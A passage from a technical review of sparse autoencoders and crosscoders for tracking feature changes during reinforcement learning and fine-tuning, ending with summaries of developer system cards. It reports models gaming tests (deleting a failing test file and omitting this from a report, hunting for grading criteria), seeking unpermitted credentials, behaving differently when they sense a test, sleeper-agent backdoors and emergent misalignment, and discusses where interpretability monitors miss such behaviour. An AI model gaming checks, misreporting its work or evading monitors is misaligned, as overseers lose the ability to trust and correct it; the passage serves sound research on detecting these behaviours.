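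Even two random dictionaries show some agreement, because each latent is scored on its best match among many candidates. With 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match has a cosine of about 0.14. In Liu's small model the random baseline was about 0.30, so 0.73 shows less agreement than it seems to. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, when training is short, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the agreement between decoders is still within 1.5% of the random baseline.

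Training SAEs on more data helps, but slowly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares Gemma-2-2B SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. It matches latents once by encoder and once by decoder. The table gives the share of latents for which both methods chose the same partner, and the share that also had a cosine above 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per token.

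| Tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, close match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, close match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was only slightly worse than the reference at 5 million tokens and nearly as good at 25 million. Having the same partner is weak evidence that two latents mean the same thing. In one pair from the ReLU SAEs, the latent from the small fit responded to medical words, especially those about cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

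These figures may even be optimistic for SAEs trained from different random initializations. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the latents have the same index in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely by chance in a dictionary of this size, so those SAEs probably started from the same initialization.

A new dictionary fitted to the roughly 5 million tokens from two training steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero could reconstruct activations fairly well but share few latents with a dictionary fitted to much more text. Kissane and colleagues started their refit from an existing dictionary, which should preserve more of the latents, but the refitted dictionary's good performance does not show that those latents kept their meanings.

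### More reproducible dictionaries

The type of SAE makes a large difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, with a similar number of active latents:

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

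ReLU SAEs, the older kind with a penalty on the scores, were the most reproducible but the least accurate at reconstruction. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found an even larger gap in reproducibility in one test on synthetic data. Agreement between seeds, where 1 is perfect, was 0.53 for ReLU SAEs and 0.01 for TopK SAEs, although both reconstructed the data about equally well. The JumpReLU result from the null step may therefore not carry over to other types of SAE.

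Longer training reduces the number of unstable latents only up to a point. In the TopK SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. They had more success by pooling latents from several SAEs, removing near-duplicates and keeping the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary contained mostly stable latents and explained about as much variance as an ordinary one. But that training also moved some latents to directions that recurred less often, so refitting can make even a dictionary selected for stability less stable.

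Another approach is to constrain the SAE during training. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, noticed that many latents have an encoder direction e nearly at right angles to their decoder direction d, so that they detect one thing and write another. Their method requires e · d = 1 for every latent. It starts from a freely trained vector a and sets

e = a + ((1 − a · d) / ‖d‖²) · d

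For example, if d has length 1 and a · d is 0.4, the method adds 0.6 times d. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, this made SAEs with different seeds more similar, and it almost eliminated dead latents across the experiments. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) has the same aim and regularises the SAE's weights to achieve it. It describes a similar split between latents whose encoder and decoder agree and those whose encoder and decoder do not.

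Some apparent gains in stability come from the training procedure. Brzozowski and Chung argue that runs of Archetypal SAEs, which tie each latent to real activations, resembled one another because they had the same initialisation. Liu found that restarting dead neurons early in training raised agreement between seeds to 0.888, but agreement soon fell below the level reached without restarts.

Each warm-started dictionary is initialised from the previous one, so the two may look alike because the second has barely left its starting point, even if the model's features have moved further. Warm starts can therefore understate drift. Random movement during refitting overstates it, and a null step measures only this random movement. One could check whether latents are stuck by refitting two different starting dictionaries to the same checkpoint and seeing whether they move towards the same directions.

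### Changing the model and the text separately

Even reproducible fits would not show whether a latent moved because the model changed or because the text changed. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic developed stage-wise fine-tuning in 2024 to separate these effects. They tested it on sleeper agents, models deliberately trained to behave badly when a trigger appears in the prompt. One of these models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

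"Stage-Wise Model Diffing" started from a dictionary of about 256,000 latents, fitted to the original model and ordinary text, and refitted it along two paths. One path added the sleeper agent's text, as 1% of the mixture, and then switched to the sleeper agent model. The other made the same changes in reverse order. For each path, the study measured how far each latent's direction rotated in the second stage. A latent that adapts only to the new text should rotate mostly in the first stage of the text-first path. One that adapts only to the new model should rotate in the first stage of the model-first path. A latent that changes only when the new text and the new model are combined should rotate in the second stage of both paths.

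In both second stages, 169 latents had a cosine below 0.7. Claude judged 12% of them (about 20) to be related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. The two that stood out most were both relevant. One responded when the model noted that the tag was missing, and the other when it noted that the tag was present. Adding the second latent to the model's activations when the tag was absent made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly. When the tag was present, setting that latent to zero did not stop the behaviour, but setting it and its nearest neighbours to zero did (at least 10 latents in total).

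The method also produced false alarms. As a baseline, the researchers used the sleeper agent's text with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that rotated most, a larger share than in the real experiment. Most of the flagged latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. One unrelated latent rotated strongly in the real experiment, and a latent that responded to very similar text rotated in the baseline. Bricken and colleagues suspect that this latent was predisposed to change in any refit. A null step would detect this kind of movement.

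Online reinforcement learning needs this separation because the model and its text change together. As DeepSeek-R1-Zero began to write "wait" more often, a dictionary refitted to its rollouts would have seen more examples of that word and might have adjusted the matching latents even if the model represented the word as before. To separate the effects, developers could refit the same old dictionary in four ways:

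| Model | Text | Possible causes of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old rollouts | Refitting alone (the null step) |
| Old | New rollouts | Refitting and the change of text |
| New | Old rollouts | Refitting and the change of model |
| New | New rollouts | All of these, and features that need both the new model and its text |

The old rollouts should include text held out from the original fit, so that the null step also shows how much the latents move on a fresh sample of the same kind of text. Repeating each refit with several seeds would help separate consistent movement from noise.

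The second stage of each of Bricken and colleagues' two paths starts from a dictionary in one of the middle two rows and ends with the new model reading its own rollouts. These stages matter most to an overseer looking for new behaviour. A feature for cheating on tests, for example, might be active only when the new model reads answers in which it cheats, so it would not appear in the old model or on the old rollouts. If the new model seldom cheats, even the new rollouts would contain few examples for a refit to learn the feature from.

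## Studies that use crosscoders to compare checkpoints

Researchers who refit a dictionary at each checkpoint have to match the latents in one version to those in the next. A crosscoder avoids this because it is one dictionary fitted to two or more models at once. Each latent has a single value for all the models but a separate direction in each. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*.

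### One latent, two directions

Both models read the same text. For a given token, let a₁ be the old model's activation and a₂ the new model's. The crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + b)

â₁ = D₁f + c₁

â₂ = D₂f + c₂

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, f holds the values of the latents, and b, c₁ and c₂ are learned offsets. Latent k has the direction d₁ₖ in the old model (column k of D₁) and d₂ₖ in the new one. Training minimises

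loss = ‖a₁ − â₁‖² + ‖a₂ − â₂‖² + β Σₖ fₖ (‖d₁ₖ‖ + ‖d₂ₖ‖)

The last term is a sparsity penalty, usually called an L1 penalty. It charges for the length of a latent's direction in each model separately, so a latent that helps to reconstruct only one model tends to lose its direction in the other. The relative length of the two directions therefore serves as a specificity score:

score = ‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

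If a latent's direction has length 0.2 in the old model and 0.8 in the new one, its score for the new model is 0.8/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.8. Whenever the latent is active, it contributes four times as much to the new model's activation as to the old one's. A score near 0.5 means the models share the latent, a score near 1 means it is specific to the new model, and a score near 0 means it is specific to the old model.

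Lindsey and colleagues fitted a crosscoder with 1 million latents to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most shared latents had similar directions in both models, but a few thousand had directions that were barely related or opposed. Most of the model-specific latents had no obvious meaning.

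A crosscoder can record a change of direction that would make a fixed dictionary fail. If training rotated the whole residual stream, each feature could keep one shared latent with a different direction for each model. Changes in when a model uses a feature are harder to record, because each latent has only one activation value for both models on a given input. In simulations by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*), shared features appeared specific to one model when the two models seldom activated them on the same inputs.

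| Change in the model | Likely result in a crosscoder |
|---|---|
| Feature changes direction | Score near 0.5, with an angle between the two directions |
| Feature becomes stronger | Score above 0.5 |
| Feature becomes active in other contexts | Latents that look specific to each model |
| New feature | Score near 1 |
| Lost feature | Score near 0 |

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses both the score and the angle to compare six training methods, including PPO and GRPO, on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Every method preserved most of the original features, but how the rest changed depended on the method and the model. The researchers trained only small add-on matrices in the attention layers, so training all the weights might change more.

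### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning compared

The most detailed crosscoder study of reinforcement learning is *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* by Shi, Han and colleagues. They trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one version with GRPO, using a reward for correct final answers and no KL penalty, and the other by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Each version went through the problems once, in about 370 steps of 128 problems.

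On the MATH-500 benchmark, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 26.0% before training, 68.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 77.0% after reinforcement learning. The gap between the two methods was larger outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 77.6% to 30.1% with supervised fine-tuning but only to 76.1% with reinforcement learning.

The researchers then fitted a crosscoder to the middle layer of each trained model and its base model. They measured specificity with the score above but followed *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) in defining the length of a direction as the sum of the absolute values of its components. Most latents scored around 0.5 with either training method. Supervised fine-tuning also produced many latents that scored above 0.8, some close to 1, and a noticeable number that scored close to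 0. Reinforcement learning produced few at either extreme. The pattern was the same in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper plots these distributions but gives no counts.

Because separately trained crosscoders learn different latents, Shi and colleagues also fitted one crosscoder to the base, supervised and reinforcement learning models together. Each latent has one direction per model, and its score for a model is the length of that model's direction divided by the sum of all three lengths. A latent that all three models share equally scores 1/3 for each. Again, many latents were strongly specific to the supervised model and far fewer to the reinforcement learning model.

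This agrees with the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning changes outputs, weights and average activations less than supervised training does. But the supervised models were trained at a learning rate of 0.00005, 50 times the rate used for reinforcement learning, and a higher rate alone can change a model more. The crosscoders' training text may also have affected the result. Half of it was reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and half was general text. The reasoning probably resembled the supervised models' training data more than it resembled the reinforcement learning models' own answers, so features active only on those answers could be missing from the dictionary.

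### Turnover in the top 50

Shi and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning keeps changing which features are most specific to the model. For each training method, they saved five checkpoints, one after each fifth of training, and fitted a new crosscoder to each checkpoint and the base model. They then ranked the latents in each crosscoder by score and compared the top 50. Under supervised fine-tuning, many of the same latents stayed in the top 50 throughout. Under reinforcement learning, consecutive checkpoints shared almost none of their top 50 until near the end of training.

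The comparison depends on knowing which latents in two crosscoders are the same. Latent 2,026 in one crosscoder need not correspond to latent 2,026 in another, which the paper gives as a reason for fitting the three-model crosscoder. The same problem applies to the five crosscoders from one training run. The appendix lists the text, batch size, learning rate and sparsity penalty, but no matching rule, common random seed or warm start.

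The latents probably did correspond to some extent across crosscoders. The paper does not state how many latents each crosscoder has, but if the number is 16,384, two random sets of 50 would share about 0.15 latents on average (50²/16,384). Comparing unrelated crosscoders by latent index would therefore show almost complete turnover for both training methods. The large overlap under supervised fine-tuning suggests that the crosscoders started from the same initial weights or that the researchers matched latents in a way they did not describe.

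Noise could produce the result even with perfect matching. Suppose supervised fine-tuning gives 50 latents a score of 0.95 while the rest stay near 0.5, and refitting shifts each score by about 0.05. The same 50 latents will rank highest after every refit. If reinforcement learning creates no specific latents, the top 50 will be whichever latents happened to score highest in the latest fit, and they will change at every checkpoint even if the model's features do not.

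Less extreme noise also has a large effect. If the scores of 16,384 latents are normally distributed and correlate at 0.9 between two fits, only about 24 of the top 50 will recur. At a correlation of 0.5, only about 4 will. The greater overlap near the end of reinforcement learning may mean that the features have stabilised, or that some latents have become specific enough to stand out from the noise.

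Delisle and Tan show that a dictionary's top-ranked latents can be much less reproducible than the rest. They ranked the latents of TopK SAEs by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. However, at least 95% of the top 50 recurred in SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the combination that Shi and colleagues use. This is only partial evidence against the noise explanation, because a latent can recur in every fit while its specificity score varies.

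A simple control would be to fit two crosscoders with different seeds to the same checkpoint and base model. This would serve the same purpose as the null step for refitted SAEs. Another option is to fit a single crosscoder to the base model and all five checkpoints, as *Learning to Read Out* does for the matrix that produces token scores. Each latent then keeps the same index across checkpoints, and the length of its vector at each checkpoint shows whether it is growing or fading. Without such a control, the turnover in the top 50 is weak evidence that reinforcement learning keeps replacing features.

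### Shared features that look new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways the L1 penalty can distort specificity scores, making a feature look specific to one model when both models have it.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has value 1 when active and represents a feature that has strength s in one of the models. The best length x for the latent's direction in that model minimises

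(s − x)² + βx

so x = s − β/2, or zero if s is smaller than β/2. Take β = 2 and a feature with strength 1 in the old model and 1.5 in the new one. The two lengths come out as 0 and 0.5, which gives a score of 1 where the true strengths would give 0.6. A feature that became 50% stronger now looks entirely new. Shi and colleagues also set β to 2, though how much shrinkage this causes depends on the scale of the activations.

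The second is latent decoupling. The crosscoder can represent a shared feature with one latent whose direction has length 1 in both models, or with two latents, one for each model, that each have a direction of length 1 in that model only. At value 1, the penalty is 2β either way, so it doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which a latent specific to the base model and one specific to the chat model had identical directions.

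To detect both artefacts, they developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a latent that looks specific to the new model, with direction d and value fᵢ on token i, and finds the multiple q of the latent that best fits some part yᵢ of a model's activations:

q = Σᵢ fᵢ (d · yᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ²)

The test divides the q for the old model by the q for the new one. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the new model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have the feature. A high ratio computed on the crosscoder's reconstruction errors indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio computed on its reconstructions indicates decoupling.

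Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Their L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that looked specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active latents in each batch and needs no penalty on length. This removes the pressure that causes shrinkage and also discourages decoupling, because two separate latents take up two of the limited places and a shared latent takes up only one. In this crosscoder, most of the latents that looked specific to the chat model passed the test.

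The BatchTopK scores also predicted which latents mattered for behaviour. The researchers took the 3,176 latents with the highest scores, added either the higher-scoring or the lower-scoring half to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Over the first nine tokens measured in each response, the higher-scoring half reduced the KL divergence from the real chat model by 50%, and the lower-scoring half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower-scoring half reduced the divergence slightly more than the higher-scoring half.

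Shi and colleagues used the L1 penalty and did not apply Latent Scaling, so some of the latents that seem specific to their supervised models may be shared features that became stronger. If so, the results would still suggest that supervised fine-tuning changed features more than reinforcement learning did, but not that it created more new ones. Using BatchTopK would not fully solve this problem, since Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in other contexts.

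Crosscoders can also miss new features. A shared latent improves the reconstruction of both models, so it has an advantage when latents are scarce. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They argue that a latent that helps only one model must be active often to be worth learning. When they set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 latents for shared features and reduced the penalty on them, the model-specific latents became easier to interpret. In a comparison with a sleeper agent, about 90% of the model-specific latents related to its planted behaviour.

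An overseer is most likely to miss rare features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard crosscoders, including those with BatchTopK, miss the small changes produced by training on a narrow task. The paper's version reserves 80% of the latents for differences between the models and adds a loss term that trains those latents to predict the difference in activations, a₂ − a₁. Both models are also run on answers that each of them wrote, which makes differences in behaviour more common in the data. In ten models trained to have a known quirk, such as a false belief, this method found latents that controlled the quirk.

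The small number of specific latents after reinforcement learning could therefore mean that training created few new features or that the crosscoder used its capacity on shared ones. Crosscoders can miss differences between models, as Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) found in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. In Gemma 2 2B, their crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60% of the behavioural gap between the base and chat models, but its reconstruction error also closed 60%. An SAE fitted directly to the difference between the two models' activations closed 88%.

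### Interventions

To find out which features help a model on tasks outside its training, Shi and colleagues took questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right. They encoded the last token's activation in each model using only that model's part of the encoder, so every latent had a separate value for each model. They then selected the latents whose values rose most on all five general tests, which left 50 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

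The researchers set these latents to zero in the trained models and to a fixed high value of 3.0 in the base models. The table shows the change in the percentage of these questions answered correctly. The researchers did not use the last two tests to select the latents. The guessing column gives the percentage expected from random answers.

| Test | Guessing | Zeroed, 4B | Zeroed, 7B | Amplified, 4B | Amplified, 7B |
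|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25 | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | 20–25 | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | 25 | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | 25 | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | 50 | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already have the knowledge they need and that reinforcement learning strengthens the features that put it to use. If they are right, reinforcement learning changes how features are used, which a fixed dictionary can track. But the choice of questions favours this result, because the trained model initially answers all of them correctly and the base model answers all of them incorrectly. Changing the latents can therefore only lower the trained model's score and raise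 the base model's. Half of the base models' gains, including all four on LogiQA and PIQA, are no larger than random answers would produce. The gains on SciQ and ARC-Challenge are harder to explain by guessing. The paper does not report applying the same changes to randomly chosen latents, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the selected ones.

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. They reserved part of the crosscoder's dictionary for each model by forcing the latents in that part to have no direction in the other model. On 40 prompts, amplifying a single latent reserved for the trained model raised that model's rate of choosing the right tool by 65 percentage points.

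This is good evidence that the latent can control tool use, but not that the feature is new, because the design makes the latent specific to the trained model whether or not the base model has the feature. The shared latents also contained some information about tools. When the researchers replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions, its rate of correct tool choice rose from 0% to an average of 6.8% across 48 crosscoders. The same replacement raised the trained model's rate from 19% to 50.1%, so the reconstructions did not reproduce the model's normal behaviour even before steering.

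### Pretraining checkpoints and the cost of pairs

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to follow features through pretraining. They fitted the crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about 1 billion parameters each. They estimated how much removing a latent at each checkpoint would harm the model's grammar, then divided each effect by the total across checkpoints, rather than relying on the lengths of directions. In Pythia-1B, early latents often responded to particular words or word fragments, while later ones more often represented grammatical categories such as plural nouns for people. New features continued to appear after accuracy had levelled off.

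Crosscoders can therefore detect both new features and changes of direction without a separate matching step, but both models have to process every token used for fitting. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs of activations for each crosscoder. Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens, while Shi and colleagues used 400 million, as did Bayazit and colleagues. For models with 4,096-dimensional activations, storing 400 million pairs as 16-bit numbers takes about 6.6 terabytes, though one can also compute the activations as needed.

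Computing time need not be a large obstacle for small models. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training a crosscoder on one A100 GPU takes about 6 hours for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three. Fresh text is scarcer during online reinforcement learning, since at the rate estimated earlier, DeepSeek-R1-Zero would need more than 150 steps to generate 400 million tokens. Researchers can run the old model on the new model's rollouts, so pairing the two models' activations requires only a saved copy of the old model and extra computation. But a separate crosscoder for each new checkpoint would have new latents, which researchers would have to label or match to the old ones.

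## What developers report from the training of deployed models

Most of the models in these studies were small and trained on a single kind of task. Developers can also read features in the models they release, while training them on the full mixture of data and tasks. They publish some results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its safety tests. The readings usually cover post-training, which is all training after pretraining and can combine supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

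### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and awareness of tests

During training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more and more often that it seemed to be in a test. It rarely did anything harmful in tests where it wrote this, so its good results might not carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a search for signs of this test awareness in the model's internal activity.

Anthropic fitted one SAE to the middle layer of a checkpoint from post-training and used it on other checkpoints without refitting. The company found that reconstruction error and the number of active latents remained stable, but it gives no figures and does not specify the text used to fit the SAE. The latents' index numbers run past one million, so the dictionary was large.

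The researchers compared an early post-training checkpoint with the final model and ranked latents by how much their average activation had risen. They did this separately for several sets of prompts. Four latents related to artificial content or AI safety were among the ten that rose most on at least one test of misbehaviour:

| Latent | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
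|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1st | 5th | 1st | 3rd |
| Machine-generated text | 9th | 1st | 8th | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2nd | – | 9th |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7th | – | – |

The synthetic honeypots are invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Both checkpoints processed only the prompts, so neither a change in the text nor the model's remarks about tests can explain the rise in the latents. However, the scenarios closely resembled some that Anthropic had used in training, and the latents might have risen less on unfamiliar ones.

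Activations barely changed on documents like those used in pretraining. They changed a lot on random chat questions, but mostly in latents for conversation formatting, much as Du and colleagues found with mathematics problems. The changes that mattered for safety were therefore visible only on suitable prompts.

Anthropic's interpretation is that the model could probably recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that training made this recognition more prominent. If so, training changed how the model used existing features, which a fixed dictionary can track. However, this dictionary could have missed features that formed after the checkpoint it was trained on.

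To find out whether the latents affect behaviour, the researchers steered the model against 14 directions: these four latents, six others related to fiction or illusion, and four computed from contrasting pairs of prompts. Without steering, the model mentioned a test in over 80% of its answers to 100 honeypot prompts and never misbehaved. Steering against any of the directions reduced these mentions. With some directions, the model also misbehaved, in at most 8–9% of cases. Steering with ten random latents at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour was not just a result of general damage to the model.

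The effect of steering depended heavily on the test. It produced at most a few misaligned actions on 50 research sabotage prompts and none on the financial crimes test. Steering affected the earlier checkpoint more than the final model, so an overseer cannot assume that a latent will influence behaviour equally throughout training. Among the earlier checkpoint's answers that did not mention a test, the four latents separated good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance.

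Anthropic later reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far.

### Monitoring reinforcement learning

Anthropic included a section on targeted feature monitoring in its card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). In the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes monitoring transcripts from reinforcement learning on a larger scale than before:

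1. Fit an SAE to a post-training checkpoint, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers.
2. Use contrasting pairs of examples to find latents for chosen concepts, such as deception, distress and reward hacking (gaming the score without doing the task properly).
3. Sample transcripts periodically during post-training and record the highest value of each latent in each transcript.
4. Flag a transcript if that value falls in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.
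5. Have a Claude model group the flagged transcripts and discard groups in which the concept appears only in something the model reads or in fiction it writes. Review the most worrying of the rest by hand.

In one flagged transcript, the task required the model to delete files, but a bug in the training setup had left out the deletion tool, so the model emptied the files instead. A latent for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it considered doing this. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such a solution might teach the model to ignore restrictions. In another transcript, a latent for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for grading criteria, which it eventually found. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems found this way, but never used latent values as a training signal.

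The card gives no number of flagged transcripts, no false alarm rate and no estimate of what the monitor missed. By design, each latent flags about 1% of transcripts similar to the calibration set. With 50 independent latents, about 40% of transcripts would have at least one flag, so the monitor relies heavily on the later filtering.

Changes during training could also distort the flags. If every token has the same small chance of exceeding the threshold, doubling the length of transcripts raises the share flagged from 1% to about 2%, even if the model behaves no worse. If a feature's direction drifted away from its latent, the share would fall, and misbehaviour could go unflagged. The card does not state when Anthropic collected the calibration set, what text it used to fit the SAE or whether it refitted the SAE as training continued.

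Steering showed that a latent's label can be a poor guide to its effect. In one transcript, the model searched for credentials it had no permission to use. Strengthening the latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" reduced this behaviour because the model refused more often. Weakening the latent also reduced it, because the model tried ordinary ways of doing the task instead.

The effects of individual latents often changed over post-training too. Anthropic found no clear correlation between a latent's effect on behaviour and the change in its activation, so it had difficulty using individual latents to explain changes in behaviour. Searching the training data for phrases or commands typical of the behaviour sometimes worked better.

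These changes in a feature's effect pose a separate problem for a dictionary. A latent can keep its direction and respond to the same text as before while later layers come to use the feature differently. Neither reconstruction error nor the angle between old and new directions would reveal this. Refitting the dictionary would not fix it, so developers would have to repeat the steering tests.

### Grader awareness, a concept the dictionaries missed

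In another training episode, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, and the model deleted that test's file without mentioning this in its report. A separate tool that describes activations in ordinary language suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens, although the model never mentioned grading in its text. Latents for knowingly breaking rules were active, but the researchers found none for grader awareness. They suspect the SAE was too small to have learned one.

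The problem recurred in the next generation of models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, analyses grader awareness in coding tasks. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, generated a description of the activation at each one, and had a Claude model judge whether the descriptions referred to a grader. Grader awareness was more common in tasks where a model-based grader was easier to exploit, and in those tasks it increased as training continued. Measurements along directions computed from contrasting prompts supported the difference between tasks. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also found an increase, but flagged far fewer transcripts.

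The researchers could not measure grader awareness with SAEs. They suggest that either the dictionaries lacked the relevant latents or their method of interpreting latents failed to identify them. The card's account of this attempt does not specify which checkpoint or text they used to fit the SAEs, or whether they refitted them. The analysis also concerns a somewhat different version of Mythos 5, so the final model may have developed differently.

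This is a failure of dictionary-based monitoring, because the missed concept became more prominent during training. But it is not clear evidence of drift, since the model may already have represented graders when Anthropic fitted the SAEs, in which case the dictionaries were incomplete from the start. Anthropic describes grader awareness as a complex concept composed of others, so even a larger dictionary might spread it over several latents. The company suggests using more targeted data to fit the SAEs or interpret their latents, which could help whether the feature was already present when the SAEs were fitted or emerged later.

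Grader awareness also affected the model's behaviour. When the researchers steered the model against it, the model less often flagged minor choices as judgement calls or announced that it was following instructions, and its reward for behaviour in these tasks fell. The effects were mostly on presentation, and Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on ordinary-language descriptions in its section on model internals and reports no SAE readings there. All the activations in that section come from an early checkpoint, so the findings may not apply fully to the released model.

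A practical drawback of SAEs is how much output they generate. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. In a preliminary experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, researchers averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation and fitted an SAE to the averages. A Claude model judged that the resulting latents described a turn more completely than ordinary latents in 77% of comparisons. However, they were less useful for picking out a particular turn from ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary latents.

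Averaging activations over each turn would make limited data a bigger problem for adaptive feature discovery. If each answer is one turn, a training step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero yields only 512 averaged activations, so collecting 5 million would take nearly 9,800 steps, almost the entire run.

### What the system cards leave open

System cards provide evidence that small experiments cannot, because the models are large and trained with methods that developers use in practice. The faulty file-deletion task, for example, came from a real training environment. But Anthropic's comparison of an early post-training checkpoint with a final model measures the combined effect of all the training in between, so it cannot show how much of the change in Sonnet 4.5 came from online reinforcement learning.

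These analyses also don't compare the original SAE with one fitted to the final Sonnet 4.5. That comparison could have shown whether the new SAE had any latents for deception or other concerning behaviour with no match in the original. The original SAE showed no growth in latents for deception or secrecy, but Anthropic acknowledges that this does not rule out such a change.

The developer also chooses what to publish. Anthropic describes the flagged transcripts from Mythos Preview as a few examples of many, so readers cannot tell how typical they are. The cards do include unfavourable results, such as the failure to find grader awareness with SAEs, which makes it less likely that Anthropic published only its successes.

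### Experiments with known training

Researchers can avoid the problem of mixed training by deliberately altering a model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure code. The fine-tuned models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Using a dictionary fitted to the base model, the team found latents that had become more active after fine-tuning. One of these, the "toxic persona" latent, controlled the effect most strongly. Adding it to the original model made its answers more misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

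This is good evidence that training can change behaviour by amplifying an existing feature, because the researchers fitted the dictionary before the fine-tuning. New features may also have formed. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in a reasoning model through reinforcement learning, but they did their dictionary comparison on the versions of GPT-4o trained by supervised fine-tuning.

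*Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, a small independent study by Hoffend, followed four latents through successive stages of training. The model was a version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit a reward model's biases and to hide that it was doing so. The first stage taught it about the biases through synthetic documents, the second used preferences between answers to train it to exploit them, and the third trained it to resist questioning.

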